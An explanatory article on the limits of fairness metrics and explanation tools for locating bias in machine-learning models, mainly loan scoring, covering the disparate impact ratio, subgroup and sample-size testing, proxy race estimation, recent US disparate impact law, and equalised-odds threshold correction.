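# The limits of fairness metrics and of explanation tools in finding the source of model bias

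## Fairness metrics, explanation tools and what counts as a source of bias

Fairness metrics and explanation tools are two ways to check a machine-learning model for bias. A fairness metric compares the model's decisions across groups of people, such as men and women. An explanation tool estimates how much each piece of information about a person affected the model's output. Lenders, employers, regulators and researchers use them on models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical care. Many also hope to use the results to find where a bias came from, which is harder than detecting it.

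Suk (2026) notes in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that work on fair testing in education dates from the 1960s and that work on fair algorithms has grown quickly since the 2010s. Much of the public attention to algorithmic fairness followed a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, places the case among the earliest and most prominent of its kind.

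### A model that scores loan applicants

A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but cannot know in advance who they are. It does have records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are inputs such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and a label, which is the recorded outcome, here "repaid" or "defaulted". A learning procedure uses these records to fit a model, which is a rule that predicts the label from the features. The model gives each new applicant a score, usually an estimated probability of repayment. The lender's decision is to approve everyone whose score is above a threshold, say 0.5.

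Baumann writes the same chain in symbols. The prediction is Ŷ = f(X), where X is the set of features and f is the fitted rule. The decision D is 1 if the prediction exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The true outcome Y is unknown when the lender decides, and the recorded label may differ from it.

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race and sex, for which the law restricts discrimination or people consider it wrong. Lenders in the United States leave race and sex out of their models, but other features can still be proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected attribute, as neighbourhood often does for race.

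The following table describes 2,000 invented applicants in two groups. It shows which rejected applicants would have repaid, information that no real lender has.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, rejected | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, rejected | 320 | 480 |

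The base rate, the share of a group that would actually repay, is 0.6 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B. The counts also determine four other rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of all applicants approved) | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 440/1,000 = 0.44 |
| True positive rate (share of those who would repay approved) | 480/600 = 0.80 | 320/400 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (share of those who would not repay approved) | 80/400 = 0.20 | 120/600 = 0.20 |
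| Positive predictive value (share of those approved who would repay) | 480/560 = 0.857 | 320/440 = 0.727 |

Each of the common fairness criteria requires some of these rates to be equal. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The model meets this criterion, and an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in either group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the model fails it by 12 percentage points. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, and the model fails this too, since about 14% of approved borrowers in Group A would default, compared with about 27% in Group B. The disparate impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.44/0.56 = 0.786, just under the four-fifths threshold that auditors commonly use as a warning.

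### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A fairness metric takes a list of decisions, each person's group and, for most metrics, the labels. It returns one rate per group, or the difference or ratio between those rates.

An explanation tool such as LIME or SHAP takes a fitted model, one person's record and usually some other records for comparison. For each input, it returns a feature attribution, which is a number for how much that input contributed to the model's output. It might report that income raised an applicant's score by 0.15 and missed payments lowered it by 0.05.

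Fairness metrics and explanation tools don't take into account how staff recorded the labels, which people are missing from the records or what loan officers do with the scores, though any of these may be the reason for a gap between groups. Criticism of the metrics and criticism of the tools mostly developed separately, but *Making Fair ML Software using Trustworthy Explanation* (Chakraborty, Peng and Menzies, 2020) brought the two together.

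The metrics above also depend on the threshold. Suppose the lender keeps every score the same but raises the threshold. In Group A, it now approves 360 of the 600 good payers and 20 of the 400 others. In Group B, it approves 200 of the 400 good payers and 60 of the 600 others. The true positive rates become 0.6 for Group A and 0.5 for Group B, and the false positive rates become 0.05 and 0.10, so the model no longer satisfies equalised odds. In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) point out that, in credit scoring generally, a metric computed on decisions depends on the threshold as well as the model, and that the threshold may reflect how much risk the lender will accept or the state of the market.

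### Six places where a bias can enter

Here, a source of bias is a step in making or using a model that, if changed, would remove or reduce the disparity. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a practice that fits this definition, in which a team lists the choices that may have contributed to a disparity and then tests whether other choices would lessen it. Naming a source is therefore a causal claim that someone can check by changing the step and running the model again.

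This definition is permissive. A lender that set its threshold at zero would approve everyone and so equalise approval rates, which makes the threshold a source of almost any gap in approvals. A useful claim about a source also has to state what else the change would make worse. US law has a version of this condition in the disparate impact doctrine, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect. Black and colleagues explain that once investigators have established such an effect, they look for an alternative model that performs equally well with less disparity.

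Bias can come from the labels, the sampling, the features, the learning procedure, the threshold or the way the model is used. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, contains allegations about the company's loan models that illustrate several of these sources. Earnest denies the allegations.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two toy examples to make the case for looking at labels and sampling separately. In the first, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. In the second, her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because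 his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new records come with the same kind of rating. Suresh and Guttag represent sampling as a function, s, and the recording of labels as another, t. Collecting more data changes s, but every new record still passes through t.

The way to fix a bad label is to replace it with a better one. Baumann describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care and used the cost of their past care as a proxy for how ill they were. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company designed one loan model at least partly to replicate its decisions on an earlier product, which the state considered arbitrary. Such a model learns whom the lender used to approve, not who repays.

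Sampling is a particular problem in credit because, as Atif and Giudici point out, lenders often fit their models only to accepted applicants, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the loan table, the lender would see outcomes for the 1,000 people it approved but would never learn that 200 of the people it rejected would have repaid. More records of approved borrowers would not supply the missing outcomes, but the lender could get some by approving a small random share of the applicants it now rejects.

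When features are the source of bias, the repair may be to remove a feature or to add information. Until September 2017 one of Earnest's models used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan default among former students of the applicant's college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, and Earnest agreed to stop using the variable. Removing a feature does not always work. Atif and Giudici cite research by Hurlin and colleagues in which correlated variables took over the role of the one removed. In other cases the model has too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimate that the random error in US credit scores is about twice as large for minority consumers as for others, and that this difference accounts for roughly half of the estimated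 disparities in access to credit. They trace the difference in error mainly to the contents of credit reports, and conclude that better scoring algorithms alone may not be enough. The repair here would be to add information about people whose files are thin or noisy.

A learning procedure can cause a gap even when the data are sound and both groups are well represented. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single rule fitted to everyone may suit no group well. It helps to use a model that can learn different relationships, or separate components for different groups.

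Lenders apply thresholds and other cut-off rules after the score, so they can change these rules without new data or retraining. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined applicants without at least a green card, before assessing their ability to repay. The company also agreed to drop that rule. But setting a separate threshold for each group makes the decision depend directly on the protected attribute, and Black and colleagues report that regulators have dismissed such methods for that reason.

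The last source of bias is how people use the model. The state alleged that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, with no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording why. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. An audit of the model's scores alone would miss this problem, and retraining the model would not fix it, because the underwriters need a rule on when they can override the model.

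Tracing a disparity to its source is difficult even for people with training. Black and colleagues lectured 37 students, who had all taken at least one machine-learning course, on how choices at each stage of the machine-learning pipeline can cause harm. They then asked the students to explain a harm in a field of their choosing. One group said a child-welfare screening tool harmed Black families because it recorded race in only three categories, though Black was one of them. Others blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. This was a half-hour classroom exercise, so it is weak evidence of how professionals with time and access to the system would perform.

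Professionals run into problems too. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to an outside investigation of racial disparities in its model. The investigators looked for a less discriminatory version by fitting models to many different subsets of the features, so they searched only one of the six places. They found a candidate that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had already updated its model.

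Some causes of a disparity are not sources in this sense. Suresh and Guttag use the term historical bias for cases in which a model reflects the world accurately but the problem lies in the world itself. If Group B in the loan table has a lower base rate because its members earn less, no lender can remove the income gap by changing its model, although it can decide how much the gap should count.

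### Four questions about a gap

Someone who calls a model biased may be answering any of four questions: whether there is a gap between groups, which inputs it comes through, what caused it, and whether it is unjustified.

Fairness metrics can show whether there is a gap between groups if the groups are large enough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that in small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, standard metrics often flag differences that are essentially noise.

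The feature attributions that explanation tools produce measure how much each input contributes to a model's score, not how much it contributes to the difference between groups. If the size of the requested loan lowers every applicant's score by 0.2, and both groups ask for the same amounts, loan size has a large attribution but contributes nothing to the difference. Conversely, Atif and Giudici note that a variable with little overall importance for the predictions can still make them less reliable for one group than for another.

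Suk argues that criteria such as equalised odds can establish that a disparity exists but cannot uncover the mechanism behind it "even with unlimited data". For example, two lenders could both report selection rates of 0.56 and 0.44, with the gap caused by a variable like the Cohort Default Rate at one and by underwriters' overrides at the other. A larger sample would make the rates more precise but would not reveal the cause of either gap.

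Whether a gap is unjustified is partly a moral and legal matter. Ferrara observes that a single metric value does not separate unjustifiable bias from the effect of legitimate, task-relevant features. Causal methods can help separate the routes by which group membership affects an outcome, but Suk notes that somebody must still judge which routes are permissible. In lending, US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business reason for a disparity.

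*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. The paper argues that approval ratios prove little, because a low ratio may reflect real differences in risk, so it compares profits instead. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. These gaps favoured Black borrowers and men, who had paid relatively little for their level of risk.

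Coots and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap and found no sign that the lender was deliberately seeking lower returns from these groups, or that the groups were better at shopping around. The lender withheld its risk score, so they built a substitute from the same features, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, which would explain at least part of the gap. They could not determine why it made these errors. One possible explanation among many, they write, is that the features omit something relevant, such as help from family in hard times. Adding race and sex to the model corrected the risk estimates for every group. Under the definition above, leaving those attributes out is therefore a source of the disparity, but US fair lending law forbids including them.

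## The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The disparate impact ratio is one of the simplest fairness metrics, because an auditor needs only each person's group and the decision. In symbols, it is:

DI = P(D = 1 | less favoured group) / P(D = 1 | more favoured group)

D = 1 stands for the favourable decision. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity, and a ratio of 0.5 means that people in the less favoured group receive favourable decisions at half the rate of the other group.

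The best-known threshold for the ratio comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact. The lender in the loan table has a ratio of 0.786, just below the threshold. The Guidelines cover hiring and promotion, not lending, but loan auditors have borrowed the rule.

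The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still be evidence of adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not be if it is based on small numbers. Audits of machine-learning models often leave out these exceptions. Ferrara describes the standard practice as computing a single value on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

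### Qualification and the choice of outcome

The formula does not account for whether the approved applicants are qualified. Suppose the lender in the loan table replaces its model with a coin flip for each applicant. It approves about 500 people in each group, so the ratio is about 1. It still makes about 1,000 loans, but about 500 go to people who would default, up from 200 with the model, and it rejects about half of the applicants in each group who would repay.

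A lender could also pass the four-fifths rule while screening applicants carefully in only one group. If it approves 500 of the 600 good payers in Group A and picks 500 people at random from Group B, the ratio is again 1, but a good payer has an 83% chance of approval in Group A and 50% in Group B.

Near the threshold, a few decisions determine the result. Eight more approvals in Group B would raise the ratio to 448/560 = 0.8, whether or not those eight people would repay. Rejecting ten more people in Group A would help nobody, but it would also raise the ratio to 440/550 = 0.8.

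The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but the lender rejects people in the second group four times as often (4% against 1%). If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.5, although the rejection rates of 98% and 99% are almost the same. The four-fifths rule is therefore strict when few applicants are selected and lenient when most are, so a lender that approves everyone in one group can reject a fifth of the other and still pass.

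Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two selection rates, rather than a limit on their ratio. This version is weaker because, when the higher selection rate is p, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 0.2p, which is below 0.2 unless p is 1. The loan table fails the ratio version, with a ratio of 0.786, but passes the difference version, with a difference of 0.12.

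Hiring usually has several stages, and the ratio can be measured at each stage or for the whole process. The overall selection rate is the product of the pass rates at each stage, so the overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios. If a CV screen and an interview each have a ratio of 0.85 against the same group, both satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of about 0.72 and does not. Calculating the ratio for each stage can help locate a source of bias because it shows where in the process a gap opens, but not what causes it.

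### Sample size

If the selection rates are the same, the ratio is the same for 50 people as for 50,000. The following table compares two audits that both have the selection rates from the loan table.

| | 50 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in Group A | 28 | 560 |
| Approved in Group B | 22 | 440 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Standard error of the difference in rates | 0.10 | 0.022 |
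| z | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.53 to 1.17 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The z value is the difference between the selection rates divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

In this formula, p_A and p_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, here 0.5. If the lender's true selection rates were equal, a z of at least 1.2 in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time, and a z of at least 5.4 would occur less than one time in a million.

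Small audits give many false alarms. A lender that truly selects 50% of each group would fall below the four-fifths line in roughly a quarter of audits with 50 people per group. Even with 1,000 people per group, a lender with a measured ratio near 0.8 can be almost certain that its selection rates differ but can't be sure which side of the line its true ratio is on, because the confidence interval includes 0.8.

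### Gaps in combinations of groups

An auditor who checks race and sex separately can miss a gap that appears only when the two are combined. The table below shows approvals for 400 invented applicants, 100 in each cell.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

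The lender approves 50% of applicants of each race and 50% of each sex, so both ratios are 1. But it approves 30% of women in Group A and 70% of men in Group A, a ratio of 0.43. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

Auditors can check every combination of attributes, but the groups soon become small. The version of the COMPAS data that Ferrara and colleagues use has six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations, many of them with few people. Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 36 groups at the usual 5% significance level would expect about two false alarms even if the model treated all the groups alike.

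To account for small groups, Kearns and colleagues multiplied the difference between a subgroup's selection rate and everyone else's by the subgroup's share of the population. In the table, women in Group A make up a quarter of applicants and have a selection rate 0.27 below that of the others, so their score is 0.067. A subgroup with a gap of 0.5 that made up only 1% of the population would score 0.005. This weighting keeps noise in tiny groups from dominating an audit, but it also hides severe treatment of small minorities. The auditor must still choose a cut-off for the score.

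### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a hypothesis test, which Ferrara's thesis includes in a broader argument against judging fairness by single values. The auditor first assumes that a subgroup has the same selection rate as everyone else, and reports a violation only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. The test can detect smaller gaps in larger subgroups.

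The auditor first counts four kinds of people: approved and rejected members of the subgroup, and approved and rejected people outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which places an interval around the difference in selection rates:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p_S(1 − p_S)/n_S + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R]

S is the subgroup and R is the rest. The test reports a violation if the interval excludes zero. In the loan example, with 1,000 people per group, the interval for Group B runs from −0.16 to −0.08, so the test reports a violation.

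If any of the four counts is below 30, the normal approximation behind this formula may be poor, so the auditor switches to a Bayesian test. The test starts with a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary person to each count. The auditor then simulates many sets of selection rates that fit the data, calculates the difference between the groups' rates in each set, and uses the middle 95% of those differences as the interval. With 50 people per group, the smallest count is 22, so the Bayesian test applies. The interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.07. Because it includes zero, the auditor finds no violation, even though the ratio is still 0.786.

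The method also shows when a group is too small to test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects half of all applicants, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine rejections for the test to detect a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of all applicants, as a sought-after employer might, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. This is because a fair process would reject 35 people in a row with a probability of 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in one direction. No statistical test of selection rates could therefore show discrimination against 20 such applicants, even if the employer rejected them all.

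Ferrara and colleagues compared their hypothesis test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the difference in selection rates, using the COMPAS data and US census records of income. They split each dataset at random 20 times and fitted a model each time. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the difference exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, depending only on which people landed in the test set. The hypothesis test found no significant gap in any of them. For a large census subgroup, the test detected a gap that fell below the fixed limit. No single cut-off on the weighted score of Kearns and colleagues could reproduce the test's results either.

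These results show that the test is more stable, but they can't show that it is correct, because nobody knows the true rate for each subgroup. A result of "no violation" may mean only that the sample is too small to detect one. In a very large audit, the test will also flag trivial gaps. With 100,000 people per group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.5% is statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.99. An auditor therefore needs to report the size of the gap alongside the test result. Because the test compares only selection rates, a lender that approved applicants at random would still pass.

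### When auditors have to guess race

An auditor needs to know each person's group to calculate the disparate impact ratio. US law generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have often guessed it from names and addresses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such guesses in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

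The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines the racial make-up of a surname with the share of each racial group that lives in an area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that an applicant with that surname lives in an area with 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its White population. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003, so the applicant has a 0.008/0.011 = 73% chance of being Black. Auditors often assign each person to the most likely group, so they would record this applicant simply as Black. A newer version of the method also uses first names. Both versions assume that name and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false where relatives with the same surname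 live near one another.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show what wrong guesses do to a measured gap. If some White people land in the group that the auditor labels Black, its average moves towards the White average. In general, the expected average for a guessed group j is a weighted mixture of the averages for the true groups:

guessed average_j = Σ_k w_jk × true average_k

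The weight w_jk is the share of people in guessed group j whose true group is k. Mixing true groups within a guessed group usually makes gaps look smaller.

Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll includes names and self-reported race. They gave each voter the average car-insurance premium for their postcode, age group and sex. All the premiums were for the same car and a standard driver with a clean record, so race could be related to price only through those three characteristics.

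| How the gap was calculated | Black–White gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Guessed race, effect of mixing alone | $1.71 |
| Guessed race, actual premiums | $3.42 |

The middle figure follows from the mixture formula. About 74% of the voters in the guessed Black group were Black and 22% were White, while 11% of the guessed White group were Black. With the smaller racial groups included, the formula gives an average for the guessed Black group that is $2.08 above the true White average, and one for the guessed White group that is $0.37 above it, a gap of $1.71.

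The gap in actual premiums was larger because the errors were not random. The method made more errors in postcodes where one racial group predominated, and it tends to assign people there to the local majority. A White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be guessed Black, and a Black person in a mostly White area is more likely to be guessed White. The gap between the guessed groups therefore partly reflects differences between neighbourhoods, which strongly affect insurance prices. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the guessed gap was still larger, at $2.27 against $1.74. Their data cover only 100 postcodes in one state, but they cite earlier research on lending that also found errors in both directions.

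High accuracy does little to prevent this. The 74% figure is the share of people classified as Black who were Black. The method classified only 65% of all the Black voters in the data as Black, and it classified 32% of them as White.

The same mixing affects the disparate impact ratio. Suppose a lender approves 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If the guessed Black group is 74% Black and 26% White, and the guessed White group is 89% White and 11% Black, the apparent selection rates are 38.9% and 48.4%. The ratio becomes 0.80 and the lender appears to pass, even if the errors in guessing race are unrelated to approval. Xin and colleagues recommend treating guessed race as a diagnostic aid, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the audit without showing that data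 to the company.

### The ratio and the legal doctrine

The disparate impact ratio is a number, distinct from the disparate impact doctrine, which is a legal rule about when unequal effects are unlawful. In employment, the doctrine comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied Title VII to a company that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. The requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and had no significant relation to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

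A case that goes to trial has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

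The ratio is relevant only to part of the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that workers could not rely on figures showing that a salmon cannery's manual staff were mostly non-white and its other staff mostly white. They had to identify the specific practice behind the imbalance. Plaintiffs must therefore claim that a particular practice caused the gap, which the ratio can't show. An employer may win despite a ratio of 0.6 if it shows that its test predicts performance, and may still face a claim at 0.85 if the gap is statistically significant.

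### The law since 2025

The federal government now opposes the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, told the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional.

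The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact doctrine only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. It would also require firm proof that the practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work equally well for the employer.

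The opinion concerns employment under Title VII, not lending, and does not address age discrimination. It also allows workers to use statistics as evidence of intent. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact claims. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, from the law firm Constangy, explains that only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove the doctrine from Title VII. Courts continue to apply the doctrine, including to software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court refused to dismiss disparate impact claims over a tool that screens job applicants, according to Constangy's *Disparate impact liability*.

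Federal enforcement has changed more than the law itself. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan of June 2026 gives priority to intentional discrimination. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has said it will stop bringing disparate impact cases. The four-fifths rule may also soon lose its official status. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw the decades-old hiring guidelines that contain the rule. Withdrawal would remove a familiar method of checking hiring practices, but workers could still sue.

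States have moved in the other direction. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office). They describe disparate impact liability as constitutional and state that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it is a sign that these states intend to keep enforcing existing ones.

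New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent audit and publish the results. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. There is no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 does not by itself violate the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

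### Arguments for and against the doctrine

The main argument against the doctrine concerns incentives. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit have a reason to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The ruling suggests that existing law already restrains such reactions, but the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the doctrine pushed the city to act on race even though it faced no real liability. The four-fifths rule adds to this pressure, since an employer can meet the threshold by making a few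 extra offers to people in the group with the lower selection rate.

The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the cost of defending a hiring test. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of study linking test results to job performance.

Supporters reply that without the doctrine, employers would not have to justify requirements that exclude qualified people for no good reason. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She adds that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the doctrine has led employers to examine their criteria more rigorously. Individual court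 cases can't settle how often employers respond to the doctrine by improving their tests and how often they respond by adjusting results by race.

Both sides accept that unequal results can reveal hidden intent, but they disagree about whether an unjustified effect is wrong without that intent. The disagreement matters for machine-learning models because an employer that doesn't intend to discriminate may buy a tool trained on biased labels. As courts apply the doctrine, once workers show that the tool causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related. If courts adopted the federal government's reading, the employer would need only a reasonable business purpose, and workers would have to prove that another tool worked just as well with less impact. Proving this can be hard even for investigators with access to the model. The less discriminatory version of Upstart's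 loan model performed somewhat worse than the original, so it would fail this standard if the same rule applied to lending.

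## Equalised odds and its dependence on correct outcome labels

The disparate impact ratio can be the same for a lender that screens both groups carefully and one that screens Group A but picks people at random from Group B. Equalised odds separates the two cases, because it compares people who would repay only with others who would repay, and people who would default only with others who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as:

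P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

G is the applicant's group, D = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means repayment. The two sides are the groups' true positive rates when y = 1 and their false positive rates when y = 0.

Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds never rules out a perfectly accurate model. Such a model would approve 600 people in Group A of the loan table and 400 in Group B. Its disparate impact ratio would be 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but its true positive rate would be 1 and its false positive rate 0 in both groups. A coin flip also satisfies equalised odds, so meeting the criterion does not show that a model is any good. The criterion also does not equalise positive predictive values, which differ between the groups in the loan table.

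Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Under this criterion, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, but the chance for people who would default can differ between groups.

### Correcting a model with separate thresholds

A lender whose model fails either criterion can correct it without retraining. The method of Hardt and colleagues leaves the scores alone and changes only how the lender turns them into decisions. For equalised odds, the lender:

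1. Calculates each group's true and false positive rates at every possible threshold, using past records of scores, groups and labels.
2. Adds the pairs of rates that it could reach by choosing at random between two thresholds.
3. Keeps only the pairs that it can reach in every group.
4. Puts a cost on each wrong approval and each wrong rejection, and picks the cheapest remaining pair.
5. Sets the thresholds that produce this pair in each group. Where a group needs two thresholds, the lender approves everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability.

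Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalised odds because only the true positive rates have to match. One threshold per group is enough, so the lender doesn't have to decide any loans at random.

In the loan example, the lender's original threshold of 0.5 and its raised threshold divide the applicants into three bands.

| Would repay / would not repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the raised threshold | 360 / 20 | 200 / 60 |
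| Between the two thresholds | 120 / 60 | 120 / 60 |
| Below the original threshold | 120 / 320 | 80 / 480 |

With the raised threshold for everyone, the lender approves 60% of good payers in Group A and 50% in Group B. To approve 60% in both, it could lower Group B's threshold until a third of the middle band clears it. If good payers and other applicants are each spread evenly across the band, this adds 40 good payers and 20 others, and the result satisfies equal opportunity.

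Equalised odds requires a further change, because the false positive rate is now 0.13 in Group B (80 of 600) and 0.05 in Group A. No threshold in Group B gives a true positive rate of 0.6 with fewer false positives, so the rate in Group A has to rise. The lender sets two thresholds in Group A, the original 0.5 and a higher one. It approves everyone above the higher one, which is 160 good payers and 9 others. Another 320 good payers and 71 others score between the two thresholds, and the lender approves each of them with a probability of 62.5%. In total, it approves 360 good payers and 53 others in Group A.

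| | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold for everyone | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Equalised odds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Moving from equal opportunity to equalised odds does not benefit Group B. In Group A, the lender makes 33 more bad loans and rejects, by lottery, 120 good payers whose scores fall between the thresholds.

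Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate the cost of each criterion. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers avoid default, and calculated its profit under each criterion as a share of the most it could earn with thresholds chosen for profit alone.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
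| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

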